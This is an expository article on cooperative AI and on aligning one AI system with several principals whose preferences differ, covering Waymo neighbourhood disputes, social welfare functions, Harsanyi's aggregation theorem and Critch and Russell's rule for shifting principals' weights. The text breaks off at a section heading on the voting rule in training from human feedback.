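# Cooperative AI and the Alignment of AI Systems with Groups Whose Preferences Differ

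## Cooperative AI and the problem of serving more than one person

Cooperative AI is a branch of artificial intelligence research on how people, machines and organisations whose interests partly conflict can do better together. It is related to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as some person or body wants. Most alignment research deals with a single person, but most deployed systems serve or affect many people who want different things. To work out what a system should do in such cases, researchers have turned to older fields that cooperation research also draws on: social choice theory (the mathematics of voting and collective decisions), bargaining theory and the study of social norms.

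Self-driving taxis are an everyday example. In June 2026 residents of Westchester, a neighbourhood of Los Angeles, complained that Waymo's driverless cars kept parking on their blocks at all hours and had turned quiet streets into a staging area (ABC7 Los Angeles, *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents*, 2026). In late July a judge in Santa Monica stopped Waymo from running two charging stations overnight, after neighbours had complained about noise, lights and traffic (FOX 11 Los Angeles, *Waymo Santa Monica charging lots banned from overnight operations*, 2026). The judge acknowledged attempts to reduce the disturbance but still found the stations to be public nuisances, and Waymo appealed within days (MyNewsLA, *Waymo Appeals Overnight Recharging Ban in Santa Monica*, 2026).

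Riders presumably want a car a minute or two away, Waymo wants its cars charged and close to demand, and nearby residents want to sleep. No setting of the dispatch software gives all three what they most want, and in Santa Monica the decision went to a court.

### The basic terms

A *principal* is a person or body on whose behalf an AI system acts. The term comes from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent, who may do something else. Waymo is clearly a principal of its fleet, and a rider is one for the length of a trip. Whether the sleeping neighbours are principals depends on the definition. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) includes them by counting both "shareholders", such as developers, companies and users, and "stakeholders", the people a system affects. Under the narrower and more usual definition,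 the neighbours are bystanders, and part of the dispute is over whether they should count as principals.

LaCroix uses the wide meaning because a system can pursue exactly the objective its designers wrote down, and let them see everything it does, yet still serve one group at another's expense. He gives predictive policing as a case where the faults compound. Biased arrest records make a poor objective, and the communities that suffer most from the resulting predictions have the least access to correct them.

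*Utility* is a number for how much a person values an outcome. Ordinal utility records only the order of someone's preferences, while cardinal utility also records how much more they value one outcome than another. Suppose one rider and one resident rate four places where the cars could wait at night (the ratings are invented).

| Where the cars wait | Rider | Resident | Sum | Minimum | Product |
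|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential streets | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Shopping streets | 7 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 21 |
| Depot across town | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Farther depot, reached through the same residential streets | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |

An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no alternative makes somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. The farther depot is not Pareto-optimal, because both people prefer the depot across town. Ordinal utilities are enough to rule it out, but not to choose among the other three places. Those are all Pareto-optimal, since switching from any one to another helps one person and hurts the other.

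To go further, one needs a *social welfare function*, a formula that scores an outcome for the group from its members' utilities. The three right-hand columns show three such formulas, each of which ranks a different option first. The sum is highest for residential streets, the product for shopping streets, and the minimum, which is the utility of the worst-off member, for the depot across town. Using the sum or the minimum also assumes that a point means the same for the rider as for the resident, which the numbers don't guarantee.

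A *policy* is the rule by which a system picks its actions or answers. It may involve chance, as it would if the dispatch software picked a street at random each night. Chatbot developers shape the policy in part through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a single score. The developers then train the chatbot by trial and error to produce answers that score well. When people disagree about which answers are better, the reward model still combines their preferences into one score per answer. RLHF therefore contains an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one choice, ranking or policy, even if no one chose the rule deliberately.

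### The research programme of 2020

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues from DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Waterloo argued that cooperation should be a field of AI research in its own right. The paper was written for a workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They thought AI researchers had focused mostly on the intelligence of single agents. The best-known successes with several agents had come in chess, Go, two-player poker and the video game StarCraft, where one side wins only if the other loses, so agents have no opportunity to learn to cooperate.

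Dafoe and colleagues sort situations by how far the parties' interests agree. Under pure common interest, whatever raises one party's payoff also raises the others'. Under pure conflict, whatever one party gains another loses. *Mixed-motive situations* fall between these extremes, with interests that partly agree and partly conflict.

The paper argues that pure conflict is the exception. If two players have two moves each and only the order of their preferences matters, there are 144 distinct games, and in the vast majority of them the players share some interest. With a third player, pure conflict almost disappears. If every gain for Ann is a loss for both Bob and Carol, then Bob and Carol share an interest and can cooperate, even if only against Ann. But counting kinds of games is weak evidence of how often each kind occurs in real life, and on that point the paper states a belief.

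A citation analysis roughly sorted papers using keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma". In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, around 10 to 15% of citations of multi-agent work were to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research.

They also distinguish two perspectives by whose welfare the researcher has in mind. Researchers taking the *individual perspective* ask how a single agent can reach its goals among others, while those taking the *planner perspective* ask how rules, prices or institutions could raise the welfare of a whole population. Traffic raises both kinds of question. A driver who has to cross several busy lanes faces an individual problem, because another driver will leave a gap only if the first can commit to moving through the lane and not staying in it. A planner would ask what congestion charge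 does people the most good, or whether a navigation app could route everyone so that some arrive sooner and nobody arrives later, while each driver still has reason to use it. Anyone who designs one system for a group is in the planner's position, even if the system looks like a personal assistant.

The bulk of the paper is about four capabilities that make cooperation possible, which the authors introduce through small games.

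*Understanding* means taking adequate account of the consequences of one's actions, of what others will do, and of the beliefs and preferences behind their behavior. For example, suppose two researchers are choosing between two problems to work on. One is happy with either as long as they collaborate, while the other strongly prefers the first. If the flexible researcher does not know this, she may pick the second and leave both worse off.

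*Communication* helps where the parties know each other's preferences but still have to settle on the same plan. In the game Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone does worse than one who hunts a hare. It is enough for one of them to say "stag", because if the other believes it and joins the hunt, the speaker does best by keeping to the plan.

Talk is less effective when interests conflict, as in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other. The table below lists the four possible outcomes and the payoffs the paper assigns them.

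| What the first driver does | What the second driver does | Payoff to the first | Payoff to the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| swerves | swerves | 1 | 1 |
| swerves | goes straight | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| goes straight | swerves | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| goes straight | goes straight | 0 | 0 |

Both drivers want to avoid a crash, which gives each 0, but each would rather be the one who goes straight. So each has a motive to announce "straight" and to pretend not to hear when the other announces it. They can therefore crash even after talking at length.

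*Commitment* solves this. If one driver can credibly commit to going straight, the other gets 0.5 by swerving and 0 by going straight, and so swerves. The same idea applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the paper's version, two players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, but a lone defector gets 1.5 and leaves the other with −0.5. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, and better information doesn't change that. But if one player can commit to cooperating if and only if the other does, the other's best move is to cooperate.

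*Institutions*, in the paper's broad sense, are sets of rules that structure behaviour. They range from conventions, such as driving on one side of the road, and informal norms to constitutions and courts. An institution can change the game itself. Players who meet repeatedly in the Prisoner's Dilemma can sustain cooperation by responding in kind to each other's moves, which they can't do if they meet only once. Dafoe and colleagues report a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

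The Chicken table also shows the limits of such capabilities. The three outcomes without a crash are all Pareto-optimal, and in each the payoffs add up to 2. Someone who wanted to maximise the sum would therefore be indifferent among them, but the drivers are not. Commitment prevents the crash and gives the larger payoff to whoever commits first. A traffic light that favours each driver half the time also prevents the crash, and gives each an average of (0.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 1. Neither driver gains by disobeying the light if the other obeys it. Both solutions count as cooperation, so preferring the traffic light requires some view about fairness, which the theory of cooperation does not supply by itself.

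### Vertical and horizontal coordination

Dafoe and colleagues describe alignment as a problem of *vertical coordination*, in which the task is to get a machine to serve a human principal whose wishes take priority. They distinguish this from *horizontal coordination*, the problem of getting two or more principals, all of whose preferences count, to act well together, which they call "the heart of Cooperative AI". When alignment succeeds, the human and the machine have a pure common interest, so the pair is a marginal case for a science of cooperation.

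The paper takes agents' fundamental preferences as given and treats aligning a single machine as largely outside the field. It does not specify what a system that serves a group should maximise. Its discussion of the planner perspective comes closest, but refers only to achieving "some notion of social welfare", without specifying which one.

They do claim that improving joint welfare is a relatively well-defined and unambiguous problem for any given situation and set of agents. This seems right as long as there is an outcome, such as a crash, that everyone wants to avoid. It seems wrong once only Pareto-optimal outcomes remain and the parties want different ones, as with the cars in the first table. A single system with several principals involves both kinds of coordination, because it has to serve its principals (the vertical problem) and they disagree (the horizontal one).

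It would be unfair to call this an oversight. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* describes a research field as a bet about which conversations will be productive, and it lists social choice theory among the areas to include. It also warns that skill at cooperating can be used to exclude or coerce others. The paper led to a $15 million foundation, according to a web page of the same title from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The Cooperative AI Foundation published its first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), in February 2025.

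### The *Nature* commentary and a reply to it

In May 2021 Allan Dafoe, Yoram Bachrach, Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel brought the argument to a wider readership in a four-page commentary in *Nature*, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". They pointed out that AI assistants and recommendation algorithms already dealt with billions of people every day, with little understanding of them. They expected systems that engage poorly with humans to fail to deliver their promised benefits and perhaps to seriously damage personal and social relationships. Larson's department, the Cheriton School of Computer Science, summarised the commentary in *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021).

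Their boldest claim was that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. This prediction would be wrong if general-purpose models cooperated well without anybody training them to. They asked for more work on cooperative games, on norms, and on tools and infrastructure that help people cooperate. They also wanted AI researchers to work with lawyers, historians, psychologists and others to build AI that aligns *fairly* with human intentions, preferences and values. The word "fairly" is relevant to groups whose members disagree, but it could mean maximizing the sum, the minimum or the product of the members' utilities.

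The commentary is the only 2021 entry on Hadfield's own list of publications. Her distinctive view is that AI should align with a society's shared and changing norms instead of with preferences extracted from people. She presents this view in other work, including her talk *Alignment is social* (2025).

Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind and wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly research digest, divided the commentary's subject into three kinds of cooperation: between AI systems, between an AI system and a human, and between humans with help from AI, as when machine translation lets people without a common language work together. He judged the programme by what it might do against catastrophic risks, and he saw a benefit in each kind. AI systems that cooperate well with any other agent should be less prone to conflicts and failed bargains. Those that cooperate well with humans should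 be easier to align with a principal and get on better with everyone else. Systems that promote cooperation among others could help with problems such as nuclear war and climate change.

Shah thought the last of these was the most promising because it leaves the most room for improvement, and he regarded the other two as almost special cases of it. An AI system that negotiates well for its principal also promotes cooperation, presumably for someone who would have negotiated less well.

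The commentary favoured multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, as a route to cooperation between AI systems. Shah found this plausible but not obvious, and suggested it might be better to fine-tune a large language model to be cooperative using human judgements. This resembles how developers now train assistants, and it raises the group problem again, since the people who supply the judgements may not agree on what a cooperative answer is.

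### Delegation by many people

A few months before the 2020 paper, a research agenda from the AI safety community had approached the subject from the side of control. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, were concerned with keeping AI from causing human extinction. They describe the relation between humans and AI as delegation and sort the cases by number, always naming the humans first:

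- *single/single*: one human stakeholder delegates to one AI system, as when a person has an assistant answer her email;
- *single/multi*: one stakeholder delegates to several systems;
- *multi/single*: several stakeholders delegate to one system, as when a committee runs it;
- *multi/multi*: several stakeholders delegate to several systems.

An institution can count as a single stakeholder if it is organised and united enough for an AI system to model it as one person. They say it is an open research question when this condition holds. Waymo may well meet the condition. The city of Santa Monica, which asked the court for the injunction, may not, because although it acts as one legal person, its inhabitants include both Waymo riders and light sleepers.

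Most technical work on AI safety had dealt with single/single delegation, and Critch and Krueger argue that such cases soon come to involve more people or more systems, a claim they call the multiplicity thesis. They expect outsiders to want a share in any system powerful enough to matter. Its creators may disagree about how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never discussed the question. The creators also have a commercial reason to sell copies, and rival groups have reasons to build their own systems.

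Critch and Krueger also present the argument that people may not need to prepare technical solutions in advance, because they have coordinated on new technology before. States signed the Montreal Protocol against ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is a precedent for the opposite view. Trading algorithms belonging to competing firms reacted to one another and caused a sudden market crash. Critch and Krueger do not predict which precedent AI will follow, but they recommend preparing anyway, because pessimistic predictions are most useful when they lead people to prevent the harm.

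When one system serves many principals, they need to be able to understand it and instruct it. Understanding it is little harder for ten people than for one, except that privacy becomes a problem. A committee member may hesitate to propose shutting the system down if it might learn of the proposal. Instructing it is much harder, because the system may need a model of how the committee deliberates as well as of what each member wants. Discussion might resolve disagreements about facts. For disagreements about values, one proposal is to look for a plan that everyone can accept, perhaps by weighting the stakeholders' different reward functions.

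Control is the ability to override a system when instruction fails. Critch and Krueger mention two ways to authorise a shutdown: all stakeholders must agree, or any one of them may order it. Requiring unanimity favours those who want the system to keep running, while a single veto favours those who want it stopped.

Critch and Krueger also observe that many stakeholders may find it easier to agree on what is "misaligned" than on what is "aligned". Nearly everyone considers extinction bad, and there may be many other outcomes that nearly everyone would consider worse than the present. A group can rule those out without settling its other differences. Like the Pareto test applied to the farther depot, this removes some options and leaves the contested ones.

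### Three designs

A developer who wants to serve a divided group can build roughly three things. Suppose 60 out of 100 people want a chatbot to answer a contested question one way and 40 want the opposite.

One possibility is to combine people's preferences through an aggregation rule into a single policy, so that every user gets the same behaviour. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) places several families of methods here, including aggregation based on social choice theory and written constitutions, which combine many inputs into "a single guiding system". Under majority rule, the 60 always get their answer and the 40 never do. Another rule might select a compromise answer that both groups can accept, if there is one.

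Another possibility is a single system whose answers reflect the *distribution of preferences*, meaning the range of preferences in the population and the share of people who hold each, rather than one verdict. The chatbot might give the majority's answer 60% of the time, set out both positions, or answer each person according to that person's own outlook. This works best when one user's answer leaves the others no worse off. Parked cars are different, because they affect everyone on the street. A fleet could still rotate among neighbourhoods in an agreed proportion, but somebody has to decide that proportion.

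The remaining design gives each person their own agent. Dafoe and colleagues expect a future of human-AI teams in which machines increasingly cooperate with each other, as fully self-driving cars might. Each agent then has one principal, so aligning it is the familiar vertical problem. In Critch and Krueger's terms, this is multi/multi delegation, whereas the other two designs are multi/single. People's disagreements remain, but they now have to be handled in the dealings between agents. What people get from those dealings depends on how capable their agents are and on the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if no agreement is reached. An agent negotiating with Waymo for the neighbours in Santa Monica could fall back on the injunction, at least while it survives the appeal. An agent for the residents of Westchester would have no such order, and if negotiations failed, their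 street would still be full of parked cars.

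## Maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities

In the example of the waiting taxis, maximising the sum, the minimum and the product each led to a different place. The best-known argument for the sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. He set conditions on how a group, or somebody choosing for it, should rank gambles, and showed that whoever meets them is maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities, without assuming that anyone should add up people's welfare.

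### Harsanyi's theorem

A person's preferences among gambles, or *lotteries*, give her utility a scale. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences among lotteries meet a few conditions, one can give each outcome a number such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher *expected utility*, the probability-weighted average of these numbers. She must rank all lotteries consistently, without sudden jumps when a probability changes slightly. Her ranking must also satisfy *independence*, which means that if she prefers lottery A to lottery B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and any third lottery C to a coin toss between B and C.

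Suppose the rider's ratings in the taxi example are utilities of this kind: 10 for residential streets, 7 for shopping streets and 4 for the depot across town. She is then indifferent between shopping streets for certain and a coin toss between the other two, because (10 + 4) / 2 = 7. Doubling all the numbers, or adding 100 to each, would describe the same preferences, so her choices determine her utilities only up to the choice of scale and zero point.

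Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, give a modern statement of Harsanyi's result. It has three assumptions:

- Each member's preferences among lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
- The group's ranking of lotteries meets them too.
- The group respects unanimity (the Pareto condition). If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group, and if some members prefer one of them and nobody prefers the other, the group prefers it as well.

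It follows that the group's utility W has the form

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

where U₁ to Uₙ are the members' utilities, a₁ to aₙ are positive weights, and b is a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

The proof starts from the Pareto condition, which implies that two lotteries are equally good for the group if each member has the same expected utility under both. W therefore depends only on the members' expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each member's expected utility is halfway between her expected utilities under the two. W is also halfway between its two values, because the group's ranking obeys the same conditions as the members' rankings. The same reasoning applies to any other odds, and a function that preserves all such weighted averages is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The weights are positive because W must rise when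 one member gains and no other member loses.

Maximising the lowest expected utility breaks these conditions. In the game of Chicken, the traffic light gives each driver an expected utility of 1, while a fixed order leaves one of them with 0.5. By this measure, randomising between the two orders is better than either order, which violates independence. A group that maximises the plain sum has no reason to prefer the light. Many people find the light fairer and conclude that independence is a bad condition for groups. Fleurbaey and Mongin trace this doubt to the economist Peter Diamond and consider it serious. It also applies to a chatbot that maximises a weighted sum, which has no reason to give a minority its answer some of the time, because randomising between two answers never scores higher than the better one.

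### Where the weights come from

The theorem shows that weights exist but doesn't determine their values. Suppose the rider has a weight of 1 and the resident a weight of w. Residential streets then score 10 + w, shopping streets 7 + 3w, the depot across town 4 + 4w and the farther depot 3 + 3w. Residential streets score highest when w is below 1.5, shopping streets when it is between 1.5 and 3, and the depot across town when it is above 3. The farther depot, which the Pareto test had already ruled out, never scores highest.

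Equal weights look like a neutral answer, but they mean nothing until the utilities share a unit. The resident's preferences stay the same if all her numbers double, to 2, 6 and 8. The plain sums then become 12, 13 and 12, and the taxis move from residential to shopping streets although nobody has changed their mind. (Ranking by the product of utilities avoids this particular problem, which is part of its appeal in bargaining theory.)

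Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes two kinds of comparison. Adding up utilities requires comparing *differences*, such as whether moving the cars benefits the resident more than it harms the rider. To maximise the minimum, one must instead compare *levels* to find which of the two is worse off. He thinks people compare differences all the time, for instance when they wonder which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket.

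Harsanyi's account of how people compare one another's utilities assumes that the same psychological laws determine everyone's utility from their circumstances and character. Nobody knows these laws well, so estimates will often be wrong, especially about people from a very different background. Harsanyi replies that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. He admits that some cases may be hopeless, such as telling whether admirers of a very obscure kind of abstract art truly enjoy it or deceive themselves.

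Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, proposes a common unit, the just perceivable increment of happiness, an idea he takes from the economist Francis Edgeworth. Another method rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best. On the original taxi numbers, shopping streets then have the highest total, about 1.24, against 1.14 for the depot across town and 1 for residential streets. This method is easy to compute, but it treats a rider who would barely notice an extra minute's wait as having as much at stake as a resident who cannot sleep.

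Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights, the Impartial Observer Theorem. The observer ranks social arrangements without knowing who she will be, with an equal chance of being each member of the group and having that member's preferences. If she follows von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, she maximises the average of everyone's utilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) survey the difficulties in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. An observer who gives up all her own preferences may no longer be anyone in particular. John Rawls denied that ignorance justifies equal probabilities. The equal weights result largely from assuming equal probabilities, because impartial observers who may choose their own probabilities arrive at different weights.

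### Whether the theorem is about welfare at all

Amartya Sen accepted the theorem's mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total welfare. He thought the theorem delivered "only linearity", a phrase that Fleurbaey and Mongin quote. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities represent how people choose among gambles, and the theorem does not connect them to how well people's lives go.

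Suppose a resident is indifferent between three quiet nights a week for certain and a coin toss between seven and none. Her utility for three nights is then halfway between her utilities for none and for seven. This may be because the first three nights do her as much good as the other four, or because every night does her equal good and she dislikes gambling. Her choices would be the same either way, even though the nights would affect her welfare differently.

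John Weymark added that whether the group's utility is a weighted sum depends on which numbers represent each person's preferences. The square root of a person's expected utility ranks all lotteries exactly as her expected utility does. If these square roots represent people's preferences, the group's utility is a weighted sum of their squares, not of the square roots themselves.

Fleurbaey and Mongin reply by imagining a planner who already has a welfare number for each person, measured independently of their von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and ranks outcomes that involve no chance by the unweighted total. Suppose this planner can extend the ranking to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. By the theorem, a weighted sum of the members' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities then gives the same ranking. Moving one unit of welfare from Ann to Bob leaves total welfare unchanged,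 so in the weighted sum Ann's loss must equal Bob's gain, whatever levels they start from. That is possible only if a unit of welfare always adds the same amount to a person's utility. The two scales therefore agree except for their units and zero points, and anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions maximises a weighted sum of welfare.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the planner can extend the ranking. Suppose the resident is indifferent between the coin toss and three certain quiet nights merely because she dislikes gambling. The toss gives her 3.5 quiet nights on average, and so more expected welfare. A planner who maximises expected welfare will therefore prefer the toss, but the Pareto condition requires the planner to be indifferent because the resident is. The assumption rules out people who merely dislike gambling in this way. Fleurbaey and Mongin know of no utilitarian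 who would reject it, but someone who shares Sen's doubts has a reason to.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not determine whether one improvement was, say, exactly twice as large as another. Harsanyi proposed a way to make them precise, so he could not have confused his measure with some other exact one. She calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup", though she agrees that the theorem supports a weighted sum but not equal weights.

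What the numbers are called matters less to the designer of an AI system than to philosophers, because anyone who accepts the three assumptions will act as if maximising some weighted sum. The dispute matters again when the designer sets the weights, because that requires a view about how much one person's gain is worth compared with another's loss.

### When the principals believe different things

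Harsanyi's theorem also depends on everyone using the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato compare this to roulette, where the game fixes the odds. In a horse race, people have to estimate the odds themselves, and they disagree. Most questions a group would give an AI system resemble the horse race.

Philippe Mongin proved in the 1990s that the theorem fails when the group's members hold different beliefs. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) summarises the result. Suppose each member maximises expected utility, and the group must also rank options by expected utility, using a single set of beliefs and utilities. Under a weak Pareto condition, the group must copy one member's beliefs or one member's utilities, and under a strong one, no such ranking exists.

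In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) kept the Pareto condition and worked out what it requires of a machine with several principals. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. They have to choose the robot's policy before anyone sees the cake.

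An equal split is worth 20 to each of them. Suppose instead that the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Bob, who has the opposite beliefs, also expects 27. Both therefore prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

No robot with fixed weights can carry it out. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. Giving everything to Alice scores 30r, giving everything to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting the cake scores 20 whatever r is. The robot gives Alice everything if r is above 2/3, gives Bob everything if r is below 1/3, and splits the cake in between. The colour doesn't affect its choice, except that at exactly 1/3 or 2/3 the robot could use it to break a tie. Even then, one of the two can expect no more than 20.

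### How the weights shift

The correct rule takes two steps to derive. Because the robot may choose at random among policies before it starts, the pairs of expected utilities it can achieve form a region without dents. At any point on the region's Pareto-optimal edge, one can lay a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it, and the slope of the line corresponds to a pair of weights. So every Pareto-optimal policy maximises

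w₁ × (Alice's expected utility) + w₂ × (Bob's expected utility)

for some starting weights w₁ and w₂. This is Harsanyi's sum, except that each expectation uses that person's own probabilities.

The other step is to sort this sum by what the robot might see. Alice's expected utility is 0.9 times her utility if the cake is red plus 0.1 times her utility if it is green, and Bob's is the reverse. The terms for a red cake are

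w₁ × 0.9 × (Alice's utility if red) + w₂ × 0.1 × (Bob's utility if red).

What the robot would do with a green cake doesn't affect these terms, so the best policy maximises their sum separately. Once the robot sees a red cake, it should act as if Alice's weight were 0.9w₁ and Bob's 0.1w₂.

In general, each principal's weight at any moment is their starting weight multiplied by the probability their initial beliefs gave to everything the machine has since observed, given its actions. The machine also uses each principal's own beliefs to predict how well an action will serve that principal. Critch and Russell prove this for any finite number of steps and state that it also holds for more than two principals.

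With equal starting weights of 0.5, a red cake changes Alice's weight to 0.45 and Bob's to 0.05:

| What the robot does with a red cake | Alice's term | Bob's term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives it all to Alice | 0.45 × 30 = 13.5 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Splits it | 0.45 × 20 = 9 | 0.05 × 20 = 1 | 10 |
| Gives it all to Bob | 0 | 0.05 × 30 = 1.5 | 1.5 |

Alice gets the cake, as the bet requires. If each had been only 60% sure, the weights after a red cake would be 0.3 and 0.2. Splitting the cake would then give a weighted sum of 10, compared with 9 for giving it all to Alice, because the bet would be worth only 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each of them. If Alice and Bob hold the same beliefs, every observation multiplies both weights by the same number, and the result is Harsanyi's theorem.

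The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule for updating beliefs. An earlier version of the paper, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), points out that the machine behaves as if either Alice or Bob were right about both the world and what to wish for, and it were unsure which. Evidence for Alice's view of the world then counts as evidence that her wishes are the right ones to serve. Critch calls this link a fiction, because being right about cakes does not make anyone's wishes more important. But the link explains how the rule avoids Mongin's impossibility result. Mongin excludes the possibility that what the machine treats as good depends on what the world turns out to be like, and under this rule it does.

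### Disagreement that would not survive a conversation

Critch and Russell assume that the principals know one another's beliefs and still disagree, and they call this assumption critical. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people start from the same probabilities and later learn each other's updated ones (and know that they know, and so on), those must be equal. Alice and Bob must therefore have disagreed before they saw any evidence. This makes the assumption a strong one, since many real disagreements arise simply because people have seen different things.

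In an example of Mongin's, two people agree on an answer that their combined information shows to be wrong. An urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew white will assume that the other drew black, and will say "odd". If both say "odd", the observer should conclude that both drew white and that the number is even. The two people would conclude the same if they heard each other's answers.

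If a machine treated the principals' first answers as fixed beliefs, it would rely on opinions that one conversation would have reversed. Critch suggests that principals might trade, with Alice accepting a lower weight on her utility in exchange for Bob's knowledge, but he leaves the procedure for future work.

### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Even if the disagreement is genuine, the bet is odd. Each owner prefers it only because they expect the other to lose. Whatever colour the cake is, one person gets 30 and the other gets 0, a total of 30, while splitting it gives a total of 40 and leaves nobody without cake. If the two utility scales are comparable, a bystander who knows nothing about the cake can be certain that the bet will produce a lower sum and a lower minimum than splitting it.

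Mongin calls such agreement *spurious unanimity*. He imagines a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a neighbour that is modernising fast. An international organisation will pay for it. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. The rest treasure that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to change little. Mongin argues that the organisation should give this agreement no weight. In his view, a bare preference is not a reason for an outsider to act, so the organisation has to look at the citizens' reasons, and these contradict each other. A memorial article, *Philippe Mongin*, gives another case, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

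He considers limiting the Pareto condition to cases where people agree about both the probabilities and the utilities behind their choice. This would avoid his impossibility result and remove the argument for betting on the cake. He doubts even this limited version because, in the urn example, two people agree about a probability and are both wrong.

Critch and Russell want shared AI systems to be attractive enough that people will agree to share them, whether the owners are a family with household robots or two nations that might otherwise race to build rival military AI. If Alice and Bob each expect a utility of 27 from one contract and 20 from another, they are more likely to sign the first, whatever an outsider thinks of their reasons.

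Which argument is stronger depends on who chooses the policy. If competent principals negotiate it themselves, overruling them needs a justification, and they may withdraw. But when a company builds one chatbot for millions of people, those users have not agreed to any bet, and the company has little reason to make one on their behalf. It could instead use a single set of probabilities, its own best estimate, with fixed weights. If the weights are equal, this policy splits the cake whatever the estimate is. However, this approach sometimes rejects an option that everyone, given their own beliefs, would have preferred.

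### Losing one's say

The effect is limited when the machine divides a single cake, but a machine that runs for years keeps multiplying the weights. Suppose Alice gives some daily event a 60% chance, Bob gives it 50%, and it happens on 60% of days. After 100 days, Alice's weight has grown about 7.5 times relative to Bob's. After 1,000 days the factor is over 500 million, and Bob has in effect stopped being a principal because his estimate was off by ten percentage points. This can happen even if the event has nothing to do with what he wants from the machine.

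Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent that follows the rule. It moves on a grid representing a frozen lake. One principal wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so each move fails with probability 0.2.

When every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. Each success multiplies the relative weight of the principal who was certain of it by 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, so eight successes multiply it by about six. On slippery ice, the first move failed. The weight of the principal who had thought this impossible fell to zero, and no later evidence could raise it.

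Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing principal's expected reward at each point along the way, by running 100 simulations from that point under the principal's own beliefs. On the firm ice, the expected reward stayed high until the agent turned and then fell sharply. On the slippery ice, it collapsed at once. They acknowledge that such a principal may be tempted to end the cooperation. A designer could guarantee everyone a minimum weight, but wherever that guarantee changed the machine's behaviour, it would block a bet the principals would have welcomed at the start.

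NIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, published its three referees' reports. One referee called the work "conceptually genius" in some sense but doubted that people would insist on a Pareto-optimal policy, since they often prefer a fairer one. The same referee thought principals might be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough. Another objected to the name, because the agent plans with models it receives in advance and does no reinforcement learning. The experiment is very small, and its agent can always see where it is, although the theory covers agents that cannot. The experiment illustrates the rule but gives no evidence that people would accept the rule.

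Critch himself listed several of the remaining problems. A policy that serves only Alice is also Pareto-optimal, so the rule needs starting weights that leave each party better off than at the disagreement point. Principals may also gain by misreporting their beliefs or utilities. A real machine would have to learn these beliefs and utilities, which the robot with the cake knows exactly. Chatbot developers have no list of people's utilities and mostly rely on RLHF instead.

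## The voting rule that training on human feedback applies

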